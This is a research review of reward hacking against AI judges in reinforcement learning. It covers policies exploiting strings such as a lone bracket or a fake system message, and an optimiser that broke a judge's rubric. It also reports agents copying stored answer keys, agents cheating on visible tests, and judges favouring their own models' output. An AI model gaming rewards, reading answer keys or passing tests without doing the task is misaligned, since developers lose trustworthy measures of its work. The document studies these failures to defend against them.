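| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
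| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, and did so within the predicted range of steps. However, the ranges were wide, such as steps 44 to 153 for the first run in the table. Lyu and colleagues also trained only on pairs whose exposures clearly differed, so these runs don't show how well the method works when two patterns have similar exposures.

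The other four runs each repeated an earlier run but added a rule that rejected one of the patterns, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. Blocking one pattern gave little protection. In the two runs where the rule blocked the first pattern the policy had originally exploited, the policy began exploiting a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later.

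The failed prediction was that the policy would exploit a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The policy never did, and instead exploited the pattern with the third-highest exposure. The judge already accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary outputs, so writing the fake message earned hardly more reward than trying to solve the problem. Exposure counts a pattern's rewards without comparing them with what other answers earn.

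### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

That comparison also explains the effect of difficulty. Lyu and colleagues ran each of four judges on two sets of problems. The original model had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones five to seven times. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on easy problems did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4, although an exposure of 1.92 had been enough for a pattern to spread on hard problems.

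In a GRPO group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$ of the responses, each accepted response has an advantage, or normalised reward, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If the judge accepts only one of the eight responses, that response has an advantage of 2.5. If the judge accepts six, each accepted response has an advantage of 0.5. An exploit can therefore change the policy more on a hard problem, where it may be the only accepted response, than on an easy one, where the judge also accepts several correct answers.

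An exploit that fails also costs more on easy problems, because most of the other responses pass. On average, the advantage of a pattern that the judge accepts with probability $f$ is proportional to

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. For pattern A, with $f = 0.6$, the formula gives 0.96 on hard problems and −0.08 on easy ones. Pattern A therefore spreads on hard problems and slowly disappears on easy ones, even with the same judge.

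Multiplying this average advantage by $\hat p$ gives a better predictor than exposure. The product ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99.3% of the time, mainly because it gives lower scores to the harmless patterns on easy problems. It would still have missed the same one of the four blocked-pattern runs, where it favoured a different wrong pattern.

The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on sets that differed only in difficulty. But the formula gives a clear reason to expect the effect, and the result fits Zhou's expectation that self-judging is most dangerous when a policy is near the limit of its abilities. Developers tend to train on problems that the policy can't yet solve reliably, and those are the problems where an exploit raises the reward most.

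### Why the more accurate judge was easier to exploit

Lyu and colleagues also trained policies against the two judges from Huang and colleagues' puzzle. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, the fine-tuned judge graded 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, and the original judge 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

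The starting policies were the same for both judges, so the difference came from the patterns that each judge accepted. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. Only one of the original judge's three runs had a pattern with an exposure above 1.92, and that was the run where the policy exploited it.

An accuracy test could not reveal this, because ordinary answers almost never contain these patterns. A judge can mark every ordinary answer correctly and still accept a lone bracket. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers improves the judge's accuracy on such a test but does nothing to preserve its behaviour on other inputs.

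Averages can hide the problem even in a probe designed to find it. Huang and colleagues reported acceptance rates for whole families of patterns, and the two judges' rates for empty symbols differed by only six points. Lyu and colleagues tested the exact strings their policies had learned to produce and found that a single string's rate can differ from its family's average by as much as 67 points.

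More accurate judges aren't necessarily easier to exploit. xVerify, the most accurate of the four main judges, gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues also saw no reward hacking when they trained against a larger version of xVerify.

Newer judges may be less vulnerable to these particular strings, though not reliably. Lyu and colleagues decided not to train against Qwen3.8-27B because it accepted only two of the 14 strings, on at most 1.5% of problems. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 85% of problems.

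### What an audit before training can establish

For this kind of audit, Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 responses from each starting policy, about 5% of what one training run generates, plus the judge's verdicts on a few hundred problems. With this data, a developer can rank the judge's known flaws and fix the most urgent first. The ranking applies only to that pairing of judge and policy, since another policy may tend to respond differently.

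It is harder to conclude that a judge is safe. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests reward checkers with large numbers of generated answers, notes that a false-positive rate of zero holds only for the cases tried. The same limit applies to samples of the policy's responses. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its true rate is probably below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to 0.19. If the judge always accepted such a pattern, the timing formula would predict exploitation at around step 1,500, though this extrapolates well beyond the data behind the formula. A clean sample is therefore reassuring for a run of 300 steps, but much less so for one of several thousand.

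The rarity of natural exploits is also the main limit of Lyu and colleagues' evidence. At the policy's natural rates, the 14 patterns would have had a combined exposure below 0.03, and the three main runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. We can't tell from this whether exposure would predict exploits that weren't planted, and a larger policy might find patterns outside the 14.

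However, the policies in Zhao's and Huang's experiments found exploits that nobody had planted, in Huang's case after more steps than Lyu and colleagues ran. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a study in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers. Models can also pick up exploits by accident from ordinary fine-tuning data. In another study the survey covers, 1.2% of the examples used to prepare six models contained reward hacking, and two began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

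Very low exploit rates are difficult to estimate. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate them for a model learning to cheat on programming tasks. The team gave the model the first few words of reasoning that leads to a known exploit, let it continue, and weighted each success by how likely the model was to write those words itself. Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce a cheating program, so prompts about cheating missed them.

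The trend in these estimates did distinguish the exploits that the model later learned. But the test was easy because it mostly compared a model trained on examples of cheating with models that were not, and it used no reinforcement learning. EleutherAI also notes that a model may find exploits that nobody is monitoring.

Even for known patterns, exposure predicts only which one the policy exploits first. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. The advantage formula explains why. Once the first exploit makes up most of each group, $q$ rises towards that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. The false-positive rate, which predicted the first exploit poorly, therefore matters more later on. In all six runs in the study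 where a second exploit emerged, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

In those three runs, a developer who fixed only the flaw with the highest exposure would have left in place the pattern that dominated by the end. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring a judge's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the judge's.

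## Three pipelines in which simple checks contradicted the judge

A trusted measure to run alongside a judge can be quick and simple. A parser can check almost instantly whether a program is valid Python, and a short script can measure how much of an answer is copied word for word from its source. Three papers from autumn 2026 describe pipelines where checks this simple revealed, or would have revealed, a failure that didn't show in the main score.

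### A judge that improved by losing its rubric

Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes several months of running automated improvement loops on contracts, compliance documents and code. In an early prototype, an AI judge rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions. The loop compared the judge's ratings with reference ratings and kept the instructions that gave the smallest average error.

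One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote unstructured prose without the rating fields. The program that read its replies failed, and a fallback silently entered a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the broken instructions. A person found the problem during an audit.

A constant rating can have the lowest average error because average error doesn't measure whether a judge can tell good code from bad. Suppose experts rate three codebases 2, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 3, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but is off by 1 every time. Giving every codebase a 3 produces an average error of 0.67 but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Counting the replies that contained ratings would have exposed the failure.

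Here the loop rewrote the judge itself instead of exploiting a fixed one. Freezing the judge's instructions would have prevented this failure, but it doesn't correct errors a judge already has.

Wahi also describes a loop that exploited a judge it could not edit. The judge compared an agent's reasons for flagging a contract clause with a human reviewer's, but gave too much weight to certain key phrases. The optimiser changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with a block of those phrases. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

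### Where the scores went wrong

Wahi sorts the failures into four groups according to where the error enters. The paper counts eleven types, though it labels twelve.

- **The judge's verdicts.** The judge was lenient towards tidy but faulty code, ranked trivial defects above serious ones and failed correct reasoning that lacked the expected wording. It also rated less accurately when it had to give the score before its reasons.
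- **The software around the judge.** Besides the fallback that hid missing ratings, a scoring script crashed on correct answers in a new layout, and a word-overlap rule failed accurate quotations that skipped standard wording.
- **The reference answers.** A data-loading bug marked some faulty contracts as compliant, and one test case required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal violation.
- **Reward hacking.** Agents read stored answer keys, the optimiser copied a judge's favourite phrases, and a judge tuned to 80% exact agreement on 15 codebases managed only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

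The data-loading bug led the optimiser to delete the tax rules from an agent's instructions. The agent had correctly reported that a contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the faulty label counted this as a mistake. A fixed answer key that contains errors can misdirect the optimisation as badly as a judge can.

Agents with access to files scored 100% on the 47 contract cases because they had opened old results and copied the expected answers. Without file access, they scored 68.1%. The copied answers included the one for the impossible test case about the full stop, which no honest reading of the contract would produce. Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

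Four rounds of changes to the rubric's content never raised the judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% in the previous round to 51.9%, which is three more codebases out of 54 than with the original rubric. The result is suggestive, but it needs repeating with human ratings, because a model supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

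### Rules that an AI approval cannot override

Wahi's remedy is an architecture called PROCTOR, in which no component can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses the agent's failures, another drafts a change to its instructions, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of the three models has tools. A separate coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved changes.

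Before the Teacher sees a draft, fixed rules check it. They reject a draft that adds more than one example or normally more than two edits, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. Let $M(p)$ be 1 if draft $p$ passes these rules and $T(p)$ be 1 if the Teacher approves it. The coordinator applies the draft only if

$$M(p)\,T(p) = 1,$$

and keeps it only if the pass rate $R$ on the training cases does not fall:

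$$R(\text{with } p) \ge R(\text{without } p).$$

The Teacher can reject a draft that passes the rules, but its approval cannot rescue a draft that fails them.

Over roughly 50 iterations, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals. Six were changes that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three were drafts that told the agent to use tools, and two were drafts with too many examples. The other two were the placeholder rubric and the impossible test case.

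The tally overstates how well the rules worked. It includes the placeholder rubric, although the paper says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. The two drafts with too many examples may have been harmless, since the drafting model's instructions allowed up to three. The tally also can't include bad changes that no rule caught.

A larger weakness is that $R$ sometimes depends on a judge. In the contract work with free-form answers, an AI judge decides whether each output satisfies a written assertion. A change that adds phrases the judge tends to accept could therefore raise $R$, and the coordinator would keep it.

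Testing on held-out cases doesn't remove this weakness if the same judge marks them, as Zhou's experiment on unseen mathematics questions showed. In Wahi's largest suite, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two more passes, on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is some evidence that the agent did not just memorise the training cases, but a bias that affects both sets could produce the same result.

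### Programs that cannot run

Judges can also miss defects that a parser finds every time. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: the base model, one trained with rewards from execution tests, and one trained with rewards from a strong AI judge. The test set had 421 Python problems from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks.

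The original evaluation had saved 32 answers per problem. For the repeat, Fetanat generated 128 per problem from the released model files, on different hardware. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each answer by reading it, without running the code.

In the table, the last three columns give the share of problems with at least one success among the 128 new answers.

| Model | Invalid code, original run | Invalid code, repeat | Judge accepts | Judge accepts and code parses | Passes execution tests |
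|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.39% | 0.40% | 97.15% | 97.15% | 44.18% |
| Rewarded by tests | 0.42% | 63.04% | 95.25% | 66.27% | 30.17% |
| Rewarded by judge | 0.42% | 66.90% | 96.44% | 66.51% | 28.27% |

Nearly all (98.6%) of the judge-trained model's invalid programs had an unmatched closing bracket. The judge accepted 60.6% of the model's invalid programs, compared with 83.4% of its valid ones. The judge-based score for 32 attempts, available for both runs, fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%.

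The way the score combined attempts also helped hide the damage. Overall, the judge accepted about 68% of the judge-trained model's answers. If every attempt independently had that chance, three attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The judge scored the base model 16 points higher than the judge-trained model with a single attempt, but 0.7 points higher with 128 attempts. Under execution tests, the gap shrank only from 22.3 to 15.9 points. Reporting the single-attempt score would have given some warning even without a parser.

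The study does not show that a model learned to exploit the judge, because the model trained on execution tests failed almost as badly, and both trained models had written valid code in the original run. A fault in releasing or loading the trained models could explain the failures, but Fetanat lacked the records to confirm that the files and settings matched, and leaves the cause open.

The evidence about the judge is stronger. Fetanat added an extra bracket to between about 10% and 60% of the base model's answers, and the judge-based score for 32 attempts moved by at most 0.24 points. With a judge this insensitive, a self-improvement loop could keep a damaged model.

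Execution tests were sometimes wrong too. The MBPP prompts left out the function name that the tests required, so a correct program that used another name could fail. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the base model's 128-attempt score on MBPP rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The last column of the table therefore doesn't reliably show how many problems each model can solve.

### Answers copied from the source

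Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds relevant documents and a model writes an answer from them. Judges can score such answers without a reference answer, for example by checking whether the documents support each claim. A passage copied from the documents easily passes this check, even if it doesn't answer the question.

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained RAG models with GRPO and a related method, GDPO. The rewards were simple word-based proxies for the criteria these judges use. The study shows that a shortcut learned from such a proxy can also earn a high score from the judge. It does not directly test optimising against a fixed judge, because the judges did not supply the training reward.

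The models learned to copy passages. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, the trained models averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the base model. Nagori counted only answers that a model stated itself, so a copied passage earned no credit. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). The copying appeared in three model families. It also appeared on papers published after the models' training data ended, so memorised text can't explain it.

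Another problem was that a faithfulness metric from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the base model's answers. Suppose a model averages 0.95 on the 65% of its answers that receive a score. Its average over all answers could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.97, depending on the missing 35%. Reporting how many answers received a score takes no extra work and would reveal the problem.

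Nagori then tested two remedies, separately and together, over six matched seeds. The copy rate was 0.27 with text cleaning alone but rose to 0.99 with a penalty for bad formatting, plausibly because text from a published paper is already well formatted, so copying it avoids the penalty and earns the reward for word overlap.

Penalising copying directly can cause other problems. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), such a penalty made Qwen3.5-9B copy less, but the share of vacuous sentences rose to 67.4% and the model declined to answer 64.5% of questions.

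Some ways of gaming a judge don't reduce accuracy. Nagori found no loss when a model repeated the question inside tags. When a model copied a passage after giving its answer, the copying added clutter but left the answer intact. Accuracy fell when the model copied text instead of answering.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) separates missing answers from wrong ones in legal reasoning. The experiment rewarded Qwen3-8B for citations, legal terms and length, whether or not it answered the question. On 320 yes/no questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072 because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 0.900 to 0.109. Among usable answers, accuracy rose from 0.556 to 0.657. *Better Call Reward* treats this as evidence that the model kept its ability but learned not to give an answer. However, the rise is based on only about 35 answers, and the model may have answered the easier questions.

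### What mechanical checks can and cannot verify

A program can check whether code parses, whether a reply has the required fields, whether software passes its tests and whether a stated answer matches a key. Even crude checks like these can expose a large false gain. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a small Qwen model's accuracy on factual questions, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from about 5% to 95% during training. A text search found the reference answer in only 6.7% of the responses marked correct. Such a search can miss correct answers that are worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

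Passing a check establishes only what the check covers. A program can parse and still compute the wrong result, and tests cover only some inputs. AI agents can also aim to pass the tests instead of doing the task properly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, 33% cheated.

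The same applies to format checks that feed into a reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends multiplying the format reward by the correctness reward instead of adding the two, so that a well-formatted wrong answer gets no reward. This method requires a reliable measure of correctness.

Mechanical checks help least with questions of usefulness, judgement and harm. One contract in Wahi's tests had an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent reported the illegal term, but the judge failed the agent for not reporting the semicolon. A program can find both defects, but a general rule for deciding which matters more would have to cover every kind of contract. A program can also check that medical advice includes the right dose, but not whether a worried parent would understand the advice or what would happen if they followed it.

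## How far judges favour their own and related models' output

When no program can check an answer, the most convenient judge is often the model that wrote it, or another model from the same company. Zhou's mathematics model and Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model both graded their own output. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. Family preference is its tendency to overrate the output of related models, as when one size of Qwen judges another.

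### Eight models that rank one another

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in medicine. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen series, answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted through the OpenEvidence platform. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, in random order and without seeing which model wrote them. It marked each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the eight. The ranking did not have to follow the marks.

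Their main measure, answer rank bias, compares how different judges rank the same answer:

$$D = \bar r_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

Here $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank that a model gives its own answer, and $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank that the other seven judges give it. Rank 1 is best, so a positive $D$ means that the judge favours its own answer. $D$ averaged 1.22 positions and was positive for all eight judges. Neither the order in which the answers appeared nor the five criteria explains the result. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, $D$ averaged 1.26.

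Ansari and colleagues also report answer score bias, which makes the same comparison with average marks instead of ranks, and the own-answer win rate, which is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. The table's two columns of average ranks follow from the win rates and rank biases. For example, Terra ranks its own answer above 93.7% of the answers from its seven competitors, so the average rank it gives itself is $1 + 7 \times 0.063 = 1.4$.

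| Judge | Rank it gives its own answer | Rank others give that answer | Rank bias | Score bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
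| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The measures disagree most for Terra, which marks its own answers lower than the other judges do but ranks them much higher. This can happen if Terra is a strict marker. Suppose it gives its own answer 3.5 and every competitor 3.3 or less, while the other judges give Terra's answer 4.25 but prefer two or three competitors. The score bias is then $3.5 - 4.25 = -0.75$, although Terra has put itself first. General strictness affects a judge's marks but not its ranks, because every judge assigns the same eight places.

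The win rate is misleading for a different reason, because it ignores how other judges rank the answer. Opus beats 99.4% of its competitors in its own ranking, but the other judges also tend to rank it near the top. Qwen 3.5 122B loses most of its comparisons but still ranks itself higher than the other judges do.

A second experiment shows how closely the win rate follows quality. The same models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, and the judges ranked each consultation after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen 3.5 122B fell from first place overall at two turns to last at eight, and its win rate in its own ranking fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, although its rank bias stayed positive throughout. Averaged over all judges, the rank bias here was 0.53 to 0.62, about half that on the single questions.

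Rank bias has its own weakness for comparing judges, because no answer can rank above first place. The other judges already rank Opus's answers second on average, so its bias could be at most about 1.0, and it was 0.97. Sol's bias could have been as high as about 3.7. We therefore can't conclude that Opus is a fairer judge than Sol.

Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so each judge is compared with the other models' judgments. A judge could in principle be right about its own answer when the other seven are wrong. That is hard to believe of all eight judges, but it could account for part of the bias in some of them.

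### Separating merit from bias

A judge whose own answers are the best should prefer them. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer will therefore make strong models look biased and weak ones look fair. Researchers have dealt with this in three ways.

Harmful bias is easiest to separate from justified self-preference on tasks with an answer key. Suppose a judge and another model answer 100 questions, exactly one of them is right each time, and the judge is right on 70. A perfect judge would pick its own answer 70 times. A judge that picks its own answer 80 times has chosen its own wrong answer at least ten times, and only those choices are evidence of harmful bias. Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, reports that stronger models are better judges on tasks of this kind, but also that they overestimate their own accuracy and that their judging suffers more when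 their own answer is wrong. This is a problem for a self-improvement loop, which depends on the judge detecting the system's mistakes.

Most tasks that need an AI judge have no answer key, so some researchers use independent quality ratings instead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, model the chance that a judge prefers its own answer as

$$P = \sigma(\delta + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

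where $\delta$ is the difference in quality between the two answers and $b$ is the judge's bias. They estimate what an unbiased judge would say from the combined verdicts of three other models, and subtract that from the judge's own verdict. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to Llama's in 52.3% of cases. This looks like mild self-preference, and Llama, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen only 50.0%. But the independent models gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself.

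On a sample of 100 pairs, the combined verdicts of the independent models agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. This agreement is enough for a rough estimate of bias, but the independent models could share preferences that people don't have.

The third method holds the answer fixed and changes the judge, as Ansari and colleagues do to measure rank bias. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how much difference this makes. They used 194 prompts and four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Every family judged every pairing of the four families' answers, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No model judged text it had written itself, so the experiment measures only family preference.

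Each judge divides one point between the two answers in a pair. Across a balanced set of pairs, the average points it gives the four families always add up to 2. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620, which leaves an average of $(2 - 0.620)/3 = 0.460$ for the other families. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497, leaving 0.501. The obvious comparison is within each judge:

- Qwen: $0.620 - 0.460 = 0.160$
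- Yi: $0.497 - 0.501 = -0.004$

By this measure Qwen is heavily biased and Yi isn't biased at all. But the other three judges also liked Qwen's answers, giving them 0.544 on average, and gave Yi's only 0.421. Comparing judges on the same family's answers gives a different result:

- Qwen: $0.620 - 0.544 = 0.076$
- Yi: $0.497 - 0.421 = 0.076$

The Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally. Qwen's bias looked larger than it was because its answers were stronger, while Yi's weaker answers hid its bias. Across the four families, the within-judge measure correlated at 0.95 with answer quality, so it mostly measured quality.

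### How large the preference for relatives is

With the better measure, judges from all four model families in Awuni and colleagues' study favoured their own family's output, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma, an average of 6.7. Controlling for human ratings of the answers did not reduce the effect, but the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so this control is noisy. The average also depends on which judges are included, falling to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge.

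Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They point out that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show by itself whether a model also favours its sibling. Their two averages together allow a rough estimate, though. Let $a$ be the advantage an answer gets from its own model, compared with judges from other families, and $b$ the advantage it gets from the sibling. The family figure is the average of the two:

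$$\frac{a+b}{2} = 1.27.$$

The earlier figure of 1.22 compares a model with all seven other judges, one of which is the sibling, so

$$a - \frac{b}{7} = 1.22.$$

The solution is $a \approx 1.4$ and $b \approx 1.2$. If both averages give every answer equal weight, judges favoured answers from another model from the same company nearly as much as their own. Using that other model as the judge would then remove very little of the bias.

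Other results suggest a smaller effect. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters judged the same stories. The judge's character shifted its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of the model that wrote a story when it came from their own family. In *User as Code*, regrading with a judge from another family left all the rankings unchanged.

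Chen and colleagues' formula shows how a judge can have a modest bias and still leave rankings unchanged. With a bias of $b = 0.5$, a judge comparing two equally good answers picks its own 62% of the time instead of 50%. If its own answer is already much better, with $\delta = 3$, the same bias raises the figure only from 95% to 97%. Family preference therefore matters most when systems are close in quality. Awuni and colleagues' average of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used leaderboard. The median gap there was 1.09 points. The two scales differ, so this comparison is only rough.

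Poor judging also accounts for some reported self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. For the Gemma judge the figure was 78.8%, so the order of the answers usually mattered more to its verdict than who wrote them.

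### Whether more capable judges are fairer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether better models show less self-preference, as they should if it were mainly a symptom of poor judging. They used 20 models and 100 everyday tasks, and had two further models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every response out of ten. They treated two responses as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. They then counted how often each judge chose its own response over an equally good one, whichever order the two appeared in, and subtracted how often the judge consistently chose a given response when neither was its own.

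Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own responses in 74.1% of cases against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of 23 points towards other models' responses. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral.

A judge can also appear neutral because its choices are inconsistent. Llama-3.2-3B chose its own response in 0.7% of cases, the same as its baseline, because it hardly ever picked the same response in both orders. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested whether each judge could identify the better of two clearly unequal responses. Thirteen models did so at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. Neither this ability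 nor the quality of a model's own responses predicted a low bias.

The baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. Either response in a pair can serve as the given one, so the baseline mainly reflects how consistent the judge is. A judge that scores long answers higher, and also writes them, would still appear to favour its own output. Part of the bias could therefore be a general preference that the judge applies to every model's output. Yang and colleagues also note that they can't fully separate self-preference from family preference.

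Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they compared sizes within one series. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, overrated its own answers by 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion version by 2.1. The two findings could both be true if size reduces this bias up to the point where a model can judge at all, and makes no consistent difference after that. Nearly all of the drop in bias comes from judges too small for serious use today.

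In three of the four model families in the medical study, all except Google's, the model that Ansari and colleagues classed as more capable had the larger rank bias. The two OpenAI judges had the largest biases. Ansari and colleagues cite a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarking.

Changing how a judge works may help more than choosing a bigger one. Yang and colleagues had each of four biased judges compare two responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the judge's five verdicts. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

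### Possible causes

The earliest explanation was that models recognise their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, found that the better a model was at telling its own text from others', the more it favoured its own. This is a correlation, so Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested the explanation by disguising the judge's own text. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the bias, as the explanation predicts. But paraphrasing the whole text, which removes the remaining traces of style, could reverse this reduction. If judges only recognised their own style, a fuller disguise should have reduced the bias further. Mahbub and Feng conclude that self-preference operates on several levels of meaning, so judges may also be responding to the content of an answer.

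A judge may also favour text that is easy for it to predict, even if it doesn't recognise the source. Awuni and colleagues calculated the probability that the judge assigned to each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25. When they added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for family preference fell by 61%. They warn that this doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of the preference, since something else could make an answer more predictable and also lead the judge to rate it higher.

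Chen and colleagues changed the wording directly by having another model rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style. The bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. This is stronger evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't show whether judges favour their own wording because they recognise it or because they find it predictable.

Shared training data could produce the same similarity between different models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes "preference leakage", in which one model generates training data for another and a judge related to the first then rewards habits the second picked up from that data. Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both, as we would expect if their answers had become more alike. This doesn't necessarily make either model a fairer judge in general,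 because both might now favour their own and each other's answers over those of a third model trained on different data.

Similar models also tend to make similar mistakes. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum about Panickssery and colleagues' paper suggests that a judge implicitly answers the question itself and checks whether the answer it is judging matches its own. Two copies of one model will agree more often than two different models, so they will more often mark each other's answers correct. Gozel's commit-first judge failed in a similar way when its own solution contained an error.

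Finally, a judge may react to being told who the author is. Chae and colleagues separated this effect from style by using material that no model had written. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, repeated this 30 times, and then rated one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Without author labels, seven of the ten rated their own choices higher on average. This preference disappeared after they accounted for how good the choices were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

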